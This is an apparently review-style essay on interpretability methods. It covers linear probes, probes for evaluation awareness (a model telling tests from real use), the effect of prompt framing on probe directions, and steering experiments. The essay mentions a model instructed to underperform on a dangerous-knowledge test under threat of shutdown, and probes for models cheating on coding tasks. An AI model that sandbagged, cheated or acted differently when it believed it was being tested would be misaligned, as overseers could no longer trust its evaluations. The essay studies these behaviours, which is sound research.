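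A linear probe can succeed on a representation that isn't organized along the probe's direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the known result that, with enough random nonlinear features, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In the paper's simulation, a network had to represent two hidden numbers. Once the network's width reached about 100, a linear probe could read both almost perfectly, even when the weights were random and untrained.

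One proposed test reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the two hidden numbers. If the representation is basically a flat map of those numbers, they should explain most of the variation in the activations. They explained 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in the random network, although a probe read the numbers equally well from both trained networks. Two further tests check whether the strongest directions of variation line up with the hidden numbers and whether a probe still works when the kind of input changes.

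They then applied the tests to image models. A probe on Meta's DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, explaining 88% of the variation in position. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. When they trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The model had learned more about position than random features provide, but position was far from the main thing its activations represented.

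Kutluozen and colleagues didn't test language models, and their standard is probably too strict for a psychological construct. A model that can write code and translate Spanish has to represent many things besides anxiety, so anxiety should explain only a small part of its activations even if a direction represents it well. The test on new kinds of input is more useful. If an anxiety probe trained on stories fails on chat messages, its direction is probably specific to stories.

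### Does the model use the information?

Palit and colleagues also removed the traced features that fed the toxicity probe but not the next-token prediction. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the most likely next token never changed. Removing the features that fed only the prediction changed that token every time but barely affected the score. They conclude that a model's internal representation of a concept and the model's output depend on largely separate computations.

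This result follows partly from the design, since they selected the probe-only features for not appearing among the main causes of the next token. The test also covers only one token, and a representation of toxicity could affect whether the model refuses a request two sentences later. Removing features that contributed to both the probe's output and the model's prediction changed the next token in 38% of toxicity prompts and 67% of truthfulness prompts. Steering along the probe's direction is a more direct test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a consistent change in behavior as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

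### The answer-basin hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that many probes for correctness, safety and social bias read the same nuisance variable, the probability that the model gives to its own answers. All the continuations that lead to the same answer form that answer's basin, and their total probability is its mass. If 48 of 64 sampled solutions to a problem end in "12", the estimated mass of "12" is 0.75. On this hypothesis, activations before the answer represent how concentrated the probability is on a few answers, and activations after an answer represent that answer's mass. A "correctness" probe would then work because models usually give correct answers more mass.

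The main evidence comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues that separated mass from correctness. They trained some probes on pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and others on pairs in which it had much less. Both sets of probes learned to score the correct answer higher. On new questions, the first set did better than a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average token probability, and the second set did worse. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three multiple-choice datasets.

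They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to prefer the one with more mass. On a set of four-option science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. Steering gave a similar result in Gemma-3-4B, where a vector built to favor correct answers gave more help to whichever answer, correct or wrong, started with more mass.

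The best reply is that mass is a nuisance variable like any other. In each of the training sets that separated mass from correctness, mass alone predicted the label, so nothing in the data favored a correctness direction over a mass direction. Given Klein's results, we would expect a probe to pick up mass under these conditions, whether or not the model also represents correctness. The experiments therefore show that accurate selection of correct answers isn't good evidence for a correctness direction, but they don't rule one out. Yu and colleagues do find that correct and wrong answers overlap more as their masses become more equal, but they show this in a plot of the two strongest directions of variation, where a weaker correctness direction might not be visible.

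Their test on free-form math problems also fits the hypothesis less well. A probe trained on cases where the correct answer had less mass still picked a correct solution for 70.7% of new problems, compared with 78.7% for a probe trained on the opposite cases. A probe that had only learned to prefer low mass should usually be wrong when the model's solutions disagree and most of them are right. But the 70.7% is hard to interpret, because Yu and colleagues don't report how often a randomly picked solution would be correct, and any probe succeeds on a problem where all 128 sampled solutions are right.

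The hypothesis applies most clearly to questions with a definite set of answers. Its implications are less clear for a desperation probe that reads a model's activations halfway through a coding task, where there are no candidate answers to compare. For correctness, the two accounts make different predictions about a probe trained on pairs of answers with equal mass. If the model represents correctness separately, the probe should still pick out correct answers on new questions, even when a wrong answer has more mass.

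## Does agreement count if the internal measure was built from behavioral prompts?

Agreement between a probe and a model's behavior is evidence only if the two could have disagreed. Researchers build most probes by prompting a model and labeling either the prompts or the answers, the same materials behavioral studies use. If those materials contain whatever drives the behavior, the probe and the behavior will agree whether or not the model has the construct being measured.

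Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, illustrate this problem. Asking a model about it is awkward, because the question "Is this a test?" suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for it in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

Their preferred probe came from 203 yes-or-no questions about whether the model was being evaluated. They filled in each question once with "yes" and once with "no", recorded the activations at the answer letter, and used the difference between the two mean activations as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labeled as testing and half as deployment,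 meaning real use, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.816. They concluded that the model internally represents the difference between tests and deployment.

The probe worked on prompts that look nothing like its training questions, which counts in its favor. But a study like this can still become circular at several points.

### Prompts that name the construct

The 203 questions are a self-report questionnaire that the researchers filled in on the model's behalf. Both versions of a pair contain the same question, so the topic of testing mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference could represent the claim "I am being tested", but it could also partly represent agreement in general, if "yes" was usually the answer that meant "I am being tested".

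If someone asked the model whether it was being tested and found that the probe score was higher when it answered "yes", they would be close to measuring the same "yes" twice, and the agreement would be method variance. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the probe on ordinary benchmarks and user requests.

### Choosing the layer on the test data

Nguyen and colleagues built a probe for each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, or 480 probes in total. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on SAD and reported that AUROC. They also set the classification threshold on SAD. For comparison, they scored random directions at the chosen layer, which gave an AUROC of 0.517. But they selected the real probe as the best of 80 and didn't repeat that selection for the random directions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's 0.816 AUROC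 came from picking the best layer.

Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting what to analyze and then testing it on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They used all the data to select points in the brain that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data into training and test halves. A classifier appeared to decode both the object type and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

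The split came too late, because the selection had already favored points whose noise happened to match in both halves. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected points without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, they could no longer decode the task, but they could still decode the type of object with about 75% accuracy. Double dipping had therefore produced the task result and inflated the accuracy for object type. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

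Noise can inflate a score much less when choosing the best of 80 layers than when choosing among thousands of points in a brain, but the effect can still be large. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built a probe from the same kind of yes-or-no questions for 11 models and reported each model's best layer on SAD. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, then rebuilt the directions for four of these models after randomly swapping "yes" and "no" within pairs. The new directions carried no information about evaluation, but their AUROCs were still 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as Manek's published values.

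For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Manek's AUROC was 0.69, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.72 or 0.70 depending on the prompt layout. Chance level for this measure is therefore not 0.5. Manek also found that the best layer came earlier in larger models. But Noël found that resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case, so its location is too imprecise to establish such a shift.

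### Testing on texts that share a format

Random directions do this well because SAD's two classes are very easy to separate. The testing prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier that only counts words, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" pointed to a test, and words like "write" pointed to a user.

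Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by adding two groups of prompts to the usual benchmark questions and casual user requests: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test, which look casual. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each group as evaluation.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the two usual groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
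|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| Casual user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected the benchmark template. Rewriting user requests in a formal tone without the template had almost no effect.

Training on all four groups may only appear to fix the problem, because this probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognize the dialogue test and the rewriting model's style. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although safety benchmarks are evaluations. So it probably learned something narrower than the difference between tests and real use.

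*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Rewriting SAD prompts lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B at recognizing tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewrites of prompts it hadn't seen. The paper concludes that the rewrites damaged the model's answers and left its internal representation intact. That would follow if the rewrites had also removed the differences in vocabulary and format between test and non-test prompts. Otherwise, a probe for format could have scored just as high, since word counts already separate the two classes well on this dataset.

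### Labels taken from the behavior

Researchers can also label activations by what the model did, but this can go wrong. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. For example, "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time, getting nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

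A probe trained to separate this model's successes from its failures could work by detecting the type of problem rather than good reasoning, because all the successes were entailment problems and all or nearly all the failures were contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos also raise the possibility that such a probe measures the model's commitment to an output.

A steering experiment supports their suspicion. They built a vector from the difference between successes and failures and added it while the model solved 500 entailment problems. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called 298 of the problems contradictions. On contradiction problems, adding the vector only at the final answer token produced the full effect, while adding it only during the written reasoning had no effect. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" instead of adding the vector gave the same accuracy on three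 other reasoning tests. The vector apparently changed which label the model chose without improving its reasoning.

These results are clearest at the dose Yuan and Vlachos selected. They write that no weaker dose repaired contradictions without harming entailments, but their list shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at several weaker doses.

The same thing could happen with a probe for cheating. If researchers label coding transcripts by whether the model cheated and train a probe on activations from just before the cheating, the probe may detect that the model is about to write a certain line of code. It would then predict cheating very well without explaining why the model cheats. Keeping all continuations of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data is a common safeguard, but it doesn't solve this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026)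 used this safeguard with probes that predicted how a model would respond to an error inserted into its reasoning, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. This shows that the probes didn't merely recognize questions, but they may still have read an answer the model had already settled on.

### One task, thirty-six framings

All the probes of evaluation awareness above depend on how their contrast prompts are worded, which isn't visible in their scores. Noël's main experiment tested how much the wording matters.

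Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment. In one evaluation framing, human supervisors are watching the session, and in one deployment framing, the model is chatting privately with an ordinary person. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs. Noël wrapped the same task texts in both framings of a pair and subtracted one framing's mean activations from the other's, so only the framings could produce a difference. Noël then used the resulting direction to score the 400 SAD prompts. As in earlier studies, the model's score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

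The main analysis used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for three of the 36 pairs. All three use the framing about human supervisors and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
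| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who used the last would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

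A correlation over four points is very noisy, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël points out that even if every sign were a coin flip, both signs would have an 83% chance of appearing under each of the six evaluation framings. The sign changes alone therefore don't show that the framings cause the trends. To address this, Noël split the SAD prompts in half 20 times and estimated the trend for each pair of framings separately in each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the halved data, so each pair has a fairly stable trend of its own.

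Noël repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from a different developer. The correlations were again a mix of positive and negative, as low as −0.62 and −0.84 and as high as nearly +1. Most trends were positive in every family (58%, 67% and 83%), so the score may tend to rise with size, but the tendency is too weak to establish with a single framing.

Two published studies had already disagreed about this trend, which weakens the objection that Noël wrote strange framings to produce strange results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models and found that scores rise with size. Manek found an irregular pattern in Qwen2.5 and a decline in Gemma 2. Both studies' correlations fall within Noël's range. But the two studies used different models, so wording may not fully explain the conflict.

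The directions also differed. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions from different pairs share something, but much less than one would expect if each were the single direction for evaluation awareness.

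The 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks. Each task text appears in both framings, so the text largely cancels out, and a single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. In Manek's question pairs, where the texts vary more, one pair recovered the direction with a cosine of only 0.14. The 0.37 doesn't have this problem because it measures what happens when the framing changes.

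### Why more prompts help where more items do not

Noël analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for measurements that depend on the choice of method. Suppose several teachers grade students' essays. The grades vary because students differ in ability, because some teachers are strict, and because some teachers prefer certain students' styles. If one teacher grades everyone, strictness doesn't change the ranking, but a preference for certain styles does. Adding more teachers helps, but having the same teacher grade ten more essays per student doesn't, because the preference affects all of them.

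Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and framing, as different framings ranked the models differently. This interaction was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and scored prompt.

The theory combines such components into a coefficient between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the scores would reproduce the ranking of the models under other framings and items. For k framings and n blocks of items, it is:

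Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

Each V is a variance. Suppose, for illustration, that the four variances are 1, 40, 3 and 4.

| Framings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

With one framing, using a hundred times as many items barely changes the result, because the largest term isn't divided by the number of items. Noël's actual estimates follow the same pattern. The coefficient was 0.018 for one framing and one block of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the study's four item blocks would raise it to 0.54.

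By convention, a coefficient of 0.80 is good enough for comparing individuals. Noël estimates that reaching it takes about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten using the variances measured in OLMo-2. Using the variances measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings is enough with four item blocks, because the remaining error from the items is too large. How the framings are counted also matters. Six evaluation and six deployment framings make 36 pairs, but treating the pairs as independent prompts raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.26 to 0.63.

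The 0.8% share depends on how much the models differ and how varied the framings are, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. It was measured on four models from one family, and the corresponding share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In all three families, though, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models.

Noël states that these results concern an estimator, the difference of means between two sets of prompts. They don't show whether models represent being tested. A model could have a stable representation of being in a test, and each framing could capture only part of it, mixed with much that is specific to the framing's wording. Researchers use the same estimator to find directions for truthfulness and refusal, so those directions may need the same check.

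### What the remedies fix

Using many framings reduces the influence of any one wording. In Noël's data, 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, and an average would preserve that part. It would also preserve any confound the framings share. For example, if every evaluation framing mentions a grader or supervisor, the average direction could still represent supervision.

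Comparing a direction with content-free directions, such as those built from randomly swapped labels, shows what score to expect from the procedure alone. Layers must be selected the same way for the content-free directions. Like control tasks for trained probes, this comparison can expose an uninformative score. But it can't distinguish a direction that tracks being tested from one that tracks multiple-choice questions if both score higher than the content-free directions.

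Directions found without labels, such as sparse autoencoder features, are learned without the researcher's contrast prompts. But the researcher still has to choose which features represent the construct, usually from short descriptions of the text that activates them. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a model they had instructed to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Steering with features related to deception or testing recovered at most 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so it is hard to attribute the better features' effect to their meaning. In a small exploratory analysis, Nayan and colleagues found that most of the features that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts responded to formatting.

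Splitting the data helps guard against noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) fitted probes for parts of speech on two halves of its training sentences, used each half's probe to check results from the other, and got highly consistent curves. But Noël's directions also agreed almost perfectly across halves, even though they changed with the framing.

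Extracting a direction from one kind of text and testing it on another is a stricter test, provided confounding features change too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, and tested it on four datasets not used to build it. This is clearly better than choosing and testing a direction on the same prompts, but one of the four datasets consists of real user conversations and another of school math problems, so a direction that responds to format could still separate them.

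*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned to have one of five hidden concepts. The study trained a probe to identify the concept under one prompting condition and training setup, then tested it under all the others. The probe's accuracy was high across conditions (guessing would give 20%), which suggested that it didn't depend on how the concept was elicited. The labels also came from the fine-tuning, not from the prompt's wording or the model's answer. Researchers rarely have such labels for anxiety, but they could train a model to have a certain disposition and check whether an existing probe detects it.

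### When agreement is still informative

Agreement can still count as evidence when the internal measure was built from behavioral prompts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection legitimate if the result is independent of the selection when there is no true effect. Researchers can apply the same rule to a direction built from behavioral prompts by asking how likely the agreement would be if the model had only the suspected nuisance factor and not the construct.

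Consider an anxiety direction built from stories about frightened people. A high score on a new story about an ambush might have a 95% probability if the direction represents anxiety, and also 95% if it represents text about danger. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agreement is worthless. Now suppose the same direction predicts, among coding tasks that mention neither danger nor feelings, which ones the model will abandon early. If that has a probability of 60% under the anxiety explanation and 10% under the danger explanation, the likelihood ratio is 6. The direction has the same origin in both cases. (A "task is difficult" direction might predict the same thing, so that explanation would need its own test.)

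Disagreement can also be informative, since shared wording should make the two measures agree. In the experiment on dangerous knowledge, the instructions said that the model was being evaluated and would be shut down if it seemed too competent. Adding a sentence saying that it was actually deployed and would not be shut down recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while steering along the evaluation-awareness probe recovered less than 5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model didn't use this representation to decide how to perform. The steering may also have been too weak. Nayan and colleagues found only marginal effects from steering at one layer in three models, but clear effects from steering at three layers in another model, where steering along random directions had no effect.

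However, an unreliable measure can produce disagreement by itself, because random error shrinks correlations. Across their models, Nayan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between probe scores and how well the models recognized tests when asked, and took this as evidence that the two are different traits. But if a probe's reliability is 0.018, as in Noël's Qwen2.5 models, its expected correlation with even a perfect measure of the same trait is at most √0.018, or about 0.13. For OLMo-2, where Noël found a reliability of 0.26, the limit is about 0.51. Nayan and colleagues used a wider range of models, which could make their scores more reliable, but we can't tell two separate traits from one trait measured badly without repeating the measurement under other framings.

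## What does steering establish as an experimental manipulation?

A psychologist who suspects that anxiety makes people cautious can make some participants anxious by telling them they will soon give a speech, then compare their choices with those of participants who expect to sit quietly. Steering is the equivalent manipulation for a language model. Researchers run the model with and without an added direction. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the added direction must have caused any difference in behavior.

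Usually they want to conclude more than that. After steering with an "anxiety" direction, they might claim that:

- pushing the model along this direction can change its behavior (susceptibility);
- the model's behavior depends on this direction when nobody is steering (natural reliance);
- the direction carries anxiety, rather than something that often accompanies it.

Steering a model along a direction can change its behavior even if the model doesn't rely on that direction when it isn't steered. Similarly, pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes of light, but normal vision doesn't work by pressure on the eye. Even if the model does normally rely on the direction, the direction might represent something other than the construct being studied, such as danger.

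### Choosing the direction

An obvious candidate for steering is the direction that works best as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this choice with a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference of means, the matrix Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, w points the same way as d. When λ is small, w gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each group.

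In the earlier example, d = (3, 4). If the variance within each group is 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, then with λ = 0, w points along (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.33, 4). It separates the groups by 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for d, so w is the better probe. But steering with w barely changes the first dimension, even though the groups differ there too.

In real models, the directions that best detected a concept also differed from those that best steered the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the best truthfulness probe was only 21% to 64% as effective as the difference of means at shifting the model toward true answers. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations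 of layer, model and concept.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. This advantage disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. A weak steering effect from an accurate probe doesn't rule out that the model uses the construct, because another direction for the same construct might have a larger effect.

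### Dose, disturbance and competence

The same dose can be large in one model and negligible in another, because activations differ in size. One solution is to use the natural dose, which is how far a real cue, such as a frightening story, moves the activations along the direction. Another is to match directions by their side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared directions at doses where this change was equal. They note that interventions matched this way may still disturb the task by different amounts.

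In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward "unknown" while they answered factual questions. Where a model had been wrong and uncertain, giving different answers when resampled, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Where a model had confidently repeated the same wrong answer, the "unknown" direction raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any steering, so a questionnaire on which a model is nearly indifferent between options could look easy to steer for reasons unrelated to the construct.

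A dose-response curve helps separate the direction's effect from this general disturbance. Ideally, the behavior changes steadily with the dose, moves the other way when the researcher reverses the sign, and at every dose changes more than it does under random directions. Very high doses are less informative because they can push activations to values the model never produces without steering, and the text deteriorates.

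Researchers should also test the steered model's general competence on unrelated tasks. If an "anxiety" vector lowers scores on arithmetic as much as on social judgment, it may just be damaging the model. But the vector could also be working as intended, since anxiety impairs people's arithmetic too. A useful comparison is a random direction that lowers scores on unrelated tasks by the same amount, because it shows how much general damage alone would change social judgment.

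### Checking that the manipulation worked

In the speech experiment, the psychologist would check the manipulation by asking participants how anxious they felt. The probe score along the steered direction can't serve as this check, because steering by α raises it by exactly α whatever the direction represents. Researchers need a measure they didn't set directly, such as a probe trained on different text and applied at a later layer. They can also use self-report, but a negative answer is hard to interpret, because steered models in the pain experiment described earlier rarely named pain even when a reader could recognize it in their answers.

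Steering that has the intended effect on average can still have the opposite effect on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, toward 36 behaviors, including a preference for small immediate rewards. Each test question had one answer that matched the behavior and one that didn't. Steering made the matching answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

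Reversals were less common when the activation differences from individual pairs of contrast prompts pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering. Newer models may behave differently, but anyone who reports that steering raised a questionnaire total should also report how many item scores fell.

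Braun also built vectors for each behavior from seven styles of prompt. Vectors from different styles had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no style steered clearly better than the others. If several very different directions can produce the same change, steering successfully with one of them doesn't establish that it is *the* direction for the behavior.

### A control handle

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal inference terms in *Position* to argue that steering identifies a control handle, something a researcher can use to change the output. Researchers often go further and say that the model represents honesty or has a refusal variable, which implies that the steering direction corresponds to a variable the model itself uses to compute its answers.

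The experiment shows only that the output changes with steering strength. The vector may mix several concepts, and it may change behavior through a mechanism that the unsteered model doesn't use. To support a stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want the vector to work on new kinds of input and to have specific effects. Ideally, researchers would also have a causal model of the computation that correctly predicts what happens when they combine the vector with other interventions.

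The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things occur together, which researchers can test with a probe. Those on the middle rung are about what happens on average when someone intervenes, which researchers can test with steering. Those on the top rung are about whether a particular answer would have been different without the component. Using this ladder, Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as belonging to a higher rung than their evidence, often because of ambiguous verbs such as "encodes".

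They consider questions on the top rung largely unverifiable without further assumptions. That may be slightly too pessimistic for language models, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component removed. But the researcher still has to decide what "removed" means. Setting an anxiety score to zero, for example, isn't the same as setting it to its average on calm prompts.

### The maze study

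Li, Chen and colleagues tested susceptibility, natural reliance and the construct separately for one direction in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026). They studied valence, which is how good or bad something is for the one experiencing it. Andy Han and colleagues had earlier proposed that training models in mazes recruits a "functional welfare axis".

In the experiment, a model makes 15 moves through a maze described in text. Landing on one kind of tile adds 15 points, and landing on another subtracts 15. At a fixed time, a wind carries the model onto one of these tiles. In half of the runs, a message three steps earlier announces which tile it will be. Each announced run is paired with an unannounced run that has the same maze and wind. The model can't avoid the wind, so the announcement gives it information without changing where the wind carries it.

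Li and colleagues computed the valence direction as the difference between mean activations after good and bad winds. They mainly used Qwen3-4B and repeated the tests on three other models.

The reports came in two wordings. After the wind, the model received either a signed number (+15 or −15) or a sentence saying that the wind had added or subtracted fifteen points. A direction built from the numeric reports had an AUROC of 0.670 on new numeric reports and 0.648 on verbal ones, so it kept 87% of its advantage over chance (0.5). Directions in the other models kept at least as much. Transfer from verbal to numeric reports was weaker, at 69% in Qwen3-4B and 37% in Gemma-3-4B.

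If the direction measures the valence of the outcome, it should work equally well whether or not the model had advance warning. A direction built from announced runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on announced runs but only 0.580 on unannounced ones, although both kinds of run ended with the same numeric report. It kept 24% of its advantage over chance, while the directions for the other models kept between 30% and 55%.

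These percentages overstate the failure to transfer. Even a direction built from unannounced runs reached only 0.670 on such runs, so good and bad outcomes are harder to tell apart in unannounced runs with either direction. Measured against that 0.670, the announced direction kept 47% of the advantage, and in Gemma-3-4B it kept all of it. The gap between 0.830 and 0.670 is still evidence that history matters. The models always answered correctly when asked whether the wind had raised or lowered their score, yet in Qwen3-4B the two outcomes differed much more clearly along the direction after an announcement.

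Li and colleagues also edited transcripts in which no score report followed the wind. Swapping the good and bad announcements slightly reversed the difference in valence scores. Swapping the sentences that said where the wind had taken the model removed only 18% of the difference. A direction for the valence of the outcome should also follow the announcement, because the announcement named the tile and the landing sentence gave only coordinates. The contrast between the two swaps is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

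The results are evidence against interpreting the direction as the valence of the outcome alone. They don't rule out valence in a broader sense, since some theories of emotion hold that how good or bad an event feels depends on what the person expected.

A bad announcement shifted Qwen3-4B's activations by about −3.4 along the valence direction. Adding this same shift to runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while shifts of equal size along each of eight random directions changed at most 1%. Making the valence shift three and six times as large changed about 21% and 50% of moves. Random shifts at six times the original size changed only 3% to 4%.

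Steering along this direction clearly affects the model's moves. But the announcement changed about 41% of moves, and steering at the natural dose reproduced only a small part of that effect. Steering in the opposite direction also changed 3.3% of moves, so counting changed moves doesn't show whether the model acted as if it expected something bad.

Before the wind, runs with good and bad announcements differed on 31.3% of moves. If the model relied on the valence direction to respond to announcements, removing that direction should have made the runs more alike. They still differed on 30.3% of moves, compared with 31.4% after removing a random direction. Removing the valence direction changed 8.2% of individual moves, but it barely changed how differently the model responded to good and bad news.

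This removal affected only one layer at the current token, so later layers could have recovered the information from the announcement's own tokens. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the model's move probabilities after good and bad announcements by 1.8%. The confidence interval included zero and excluded reductions of more than about 6%. Gemma-3-4B may rely on its direction somewhat more. Setting the component along that direction to its average in runs without an announcement reduced the difference in moves from about 51% to 45%. Deleting the whole component changed about half of all moves, so Li and colleagues didn't treat that as a selective test.

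### Training made the direction matter more and steering work less

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for collecting points, and repeated the tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves changed by injecting the natural dose | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Moves changed by six times that dose | about 50% | 7.0% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |
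| Direction's share of the explained variation in future reward | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Advantage kept from announced to unannounced runs | 24% | 40% |

After training, the model relied more on the direction but was harder to steer with it. A researcher who judged the direction's importance only by how well it steers would have concluded that training made it less important. Steering probably became less effective because the trained model's moves were more deterministic, so steering of a given strength changed fewer of them.

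The direction also became much better at predicting future reward, beyond what factors such as position and progress already predicted. Li and colleagues conclude that dependence on history persisted. But the share of the advantage kept, measured against the ceiling for unannounced runs, rose from 47% to 80%, so training may have reduced that dependence more than their figure suggests. All these changes come from one training run. In a second run with smaller batches and a different schedule, the direction's share of explained reward rose only to 8.8%.

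### Testing a vector against its nearest rival

Comparing a vector with random directions can't show whether it carries anxiety or general distress, because a random vector carries neither. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, instead compare a vector with one built in the same way for a competing construct. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between activations under an instruction to apply the framework and activations under a neutral instruction.

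They steered three models on moral dilemmas and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both kinds of reasoning. If K and U are the two scores, and v_K and v_U are the two vectors, the specificity of the pair is:

½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

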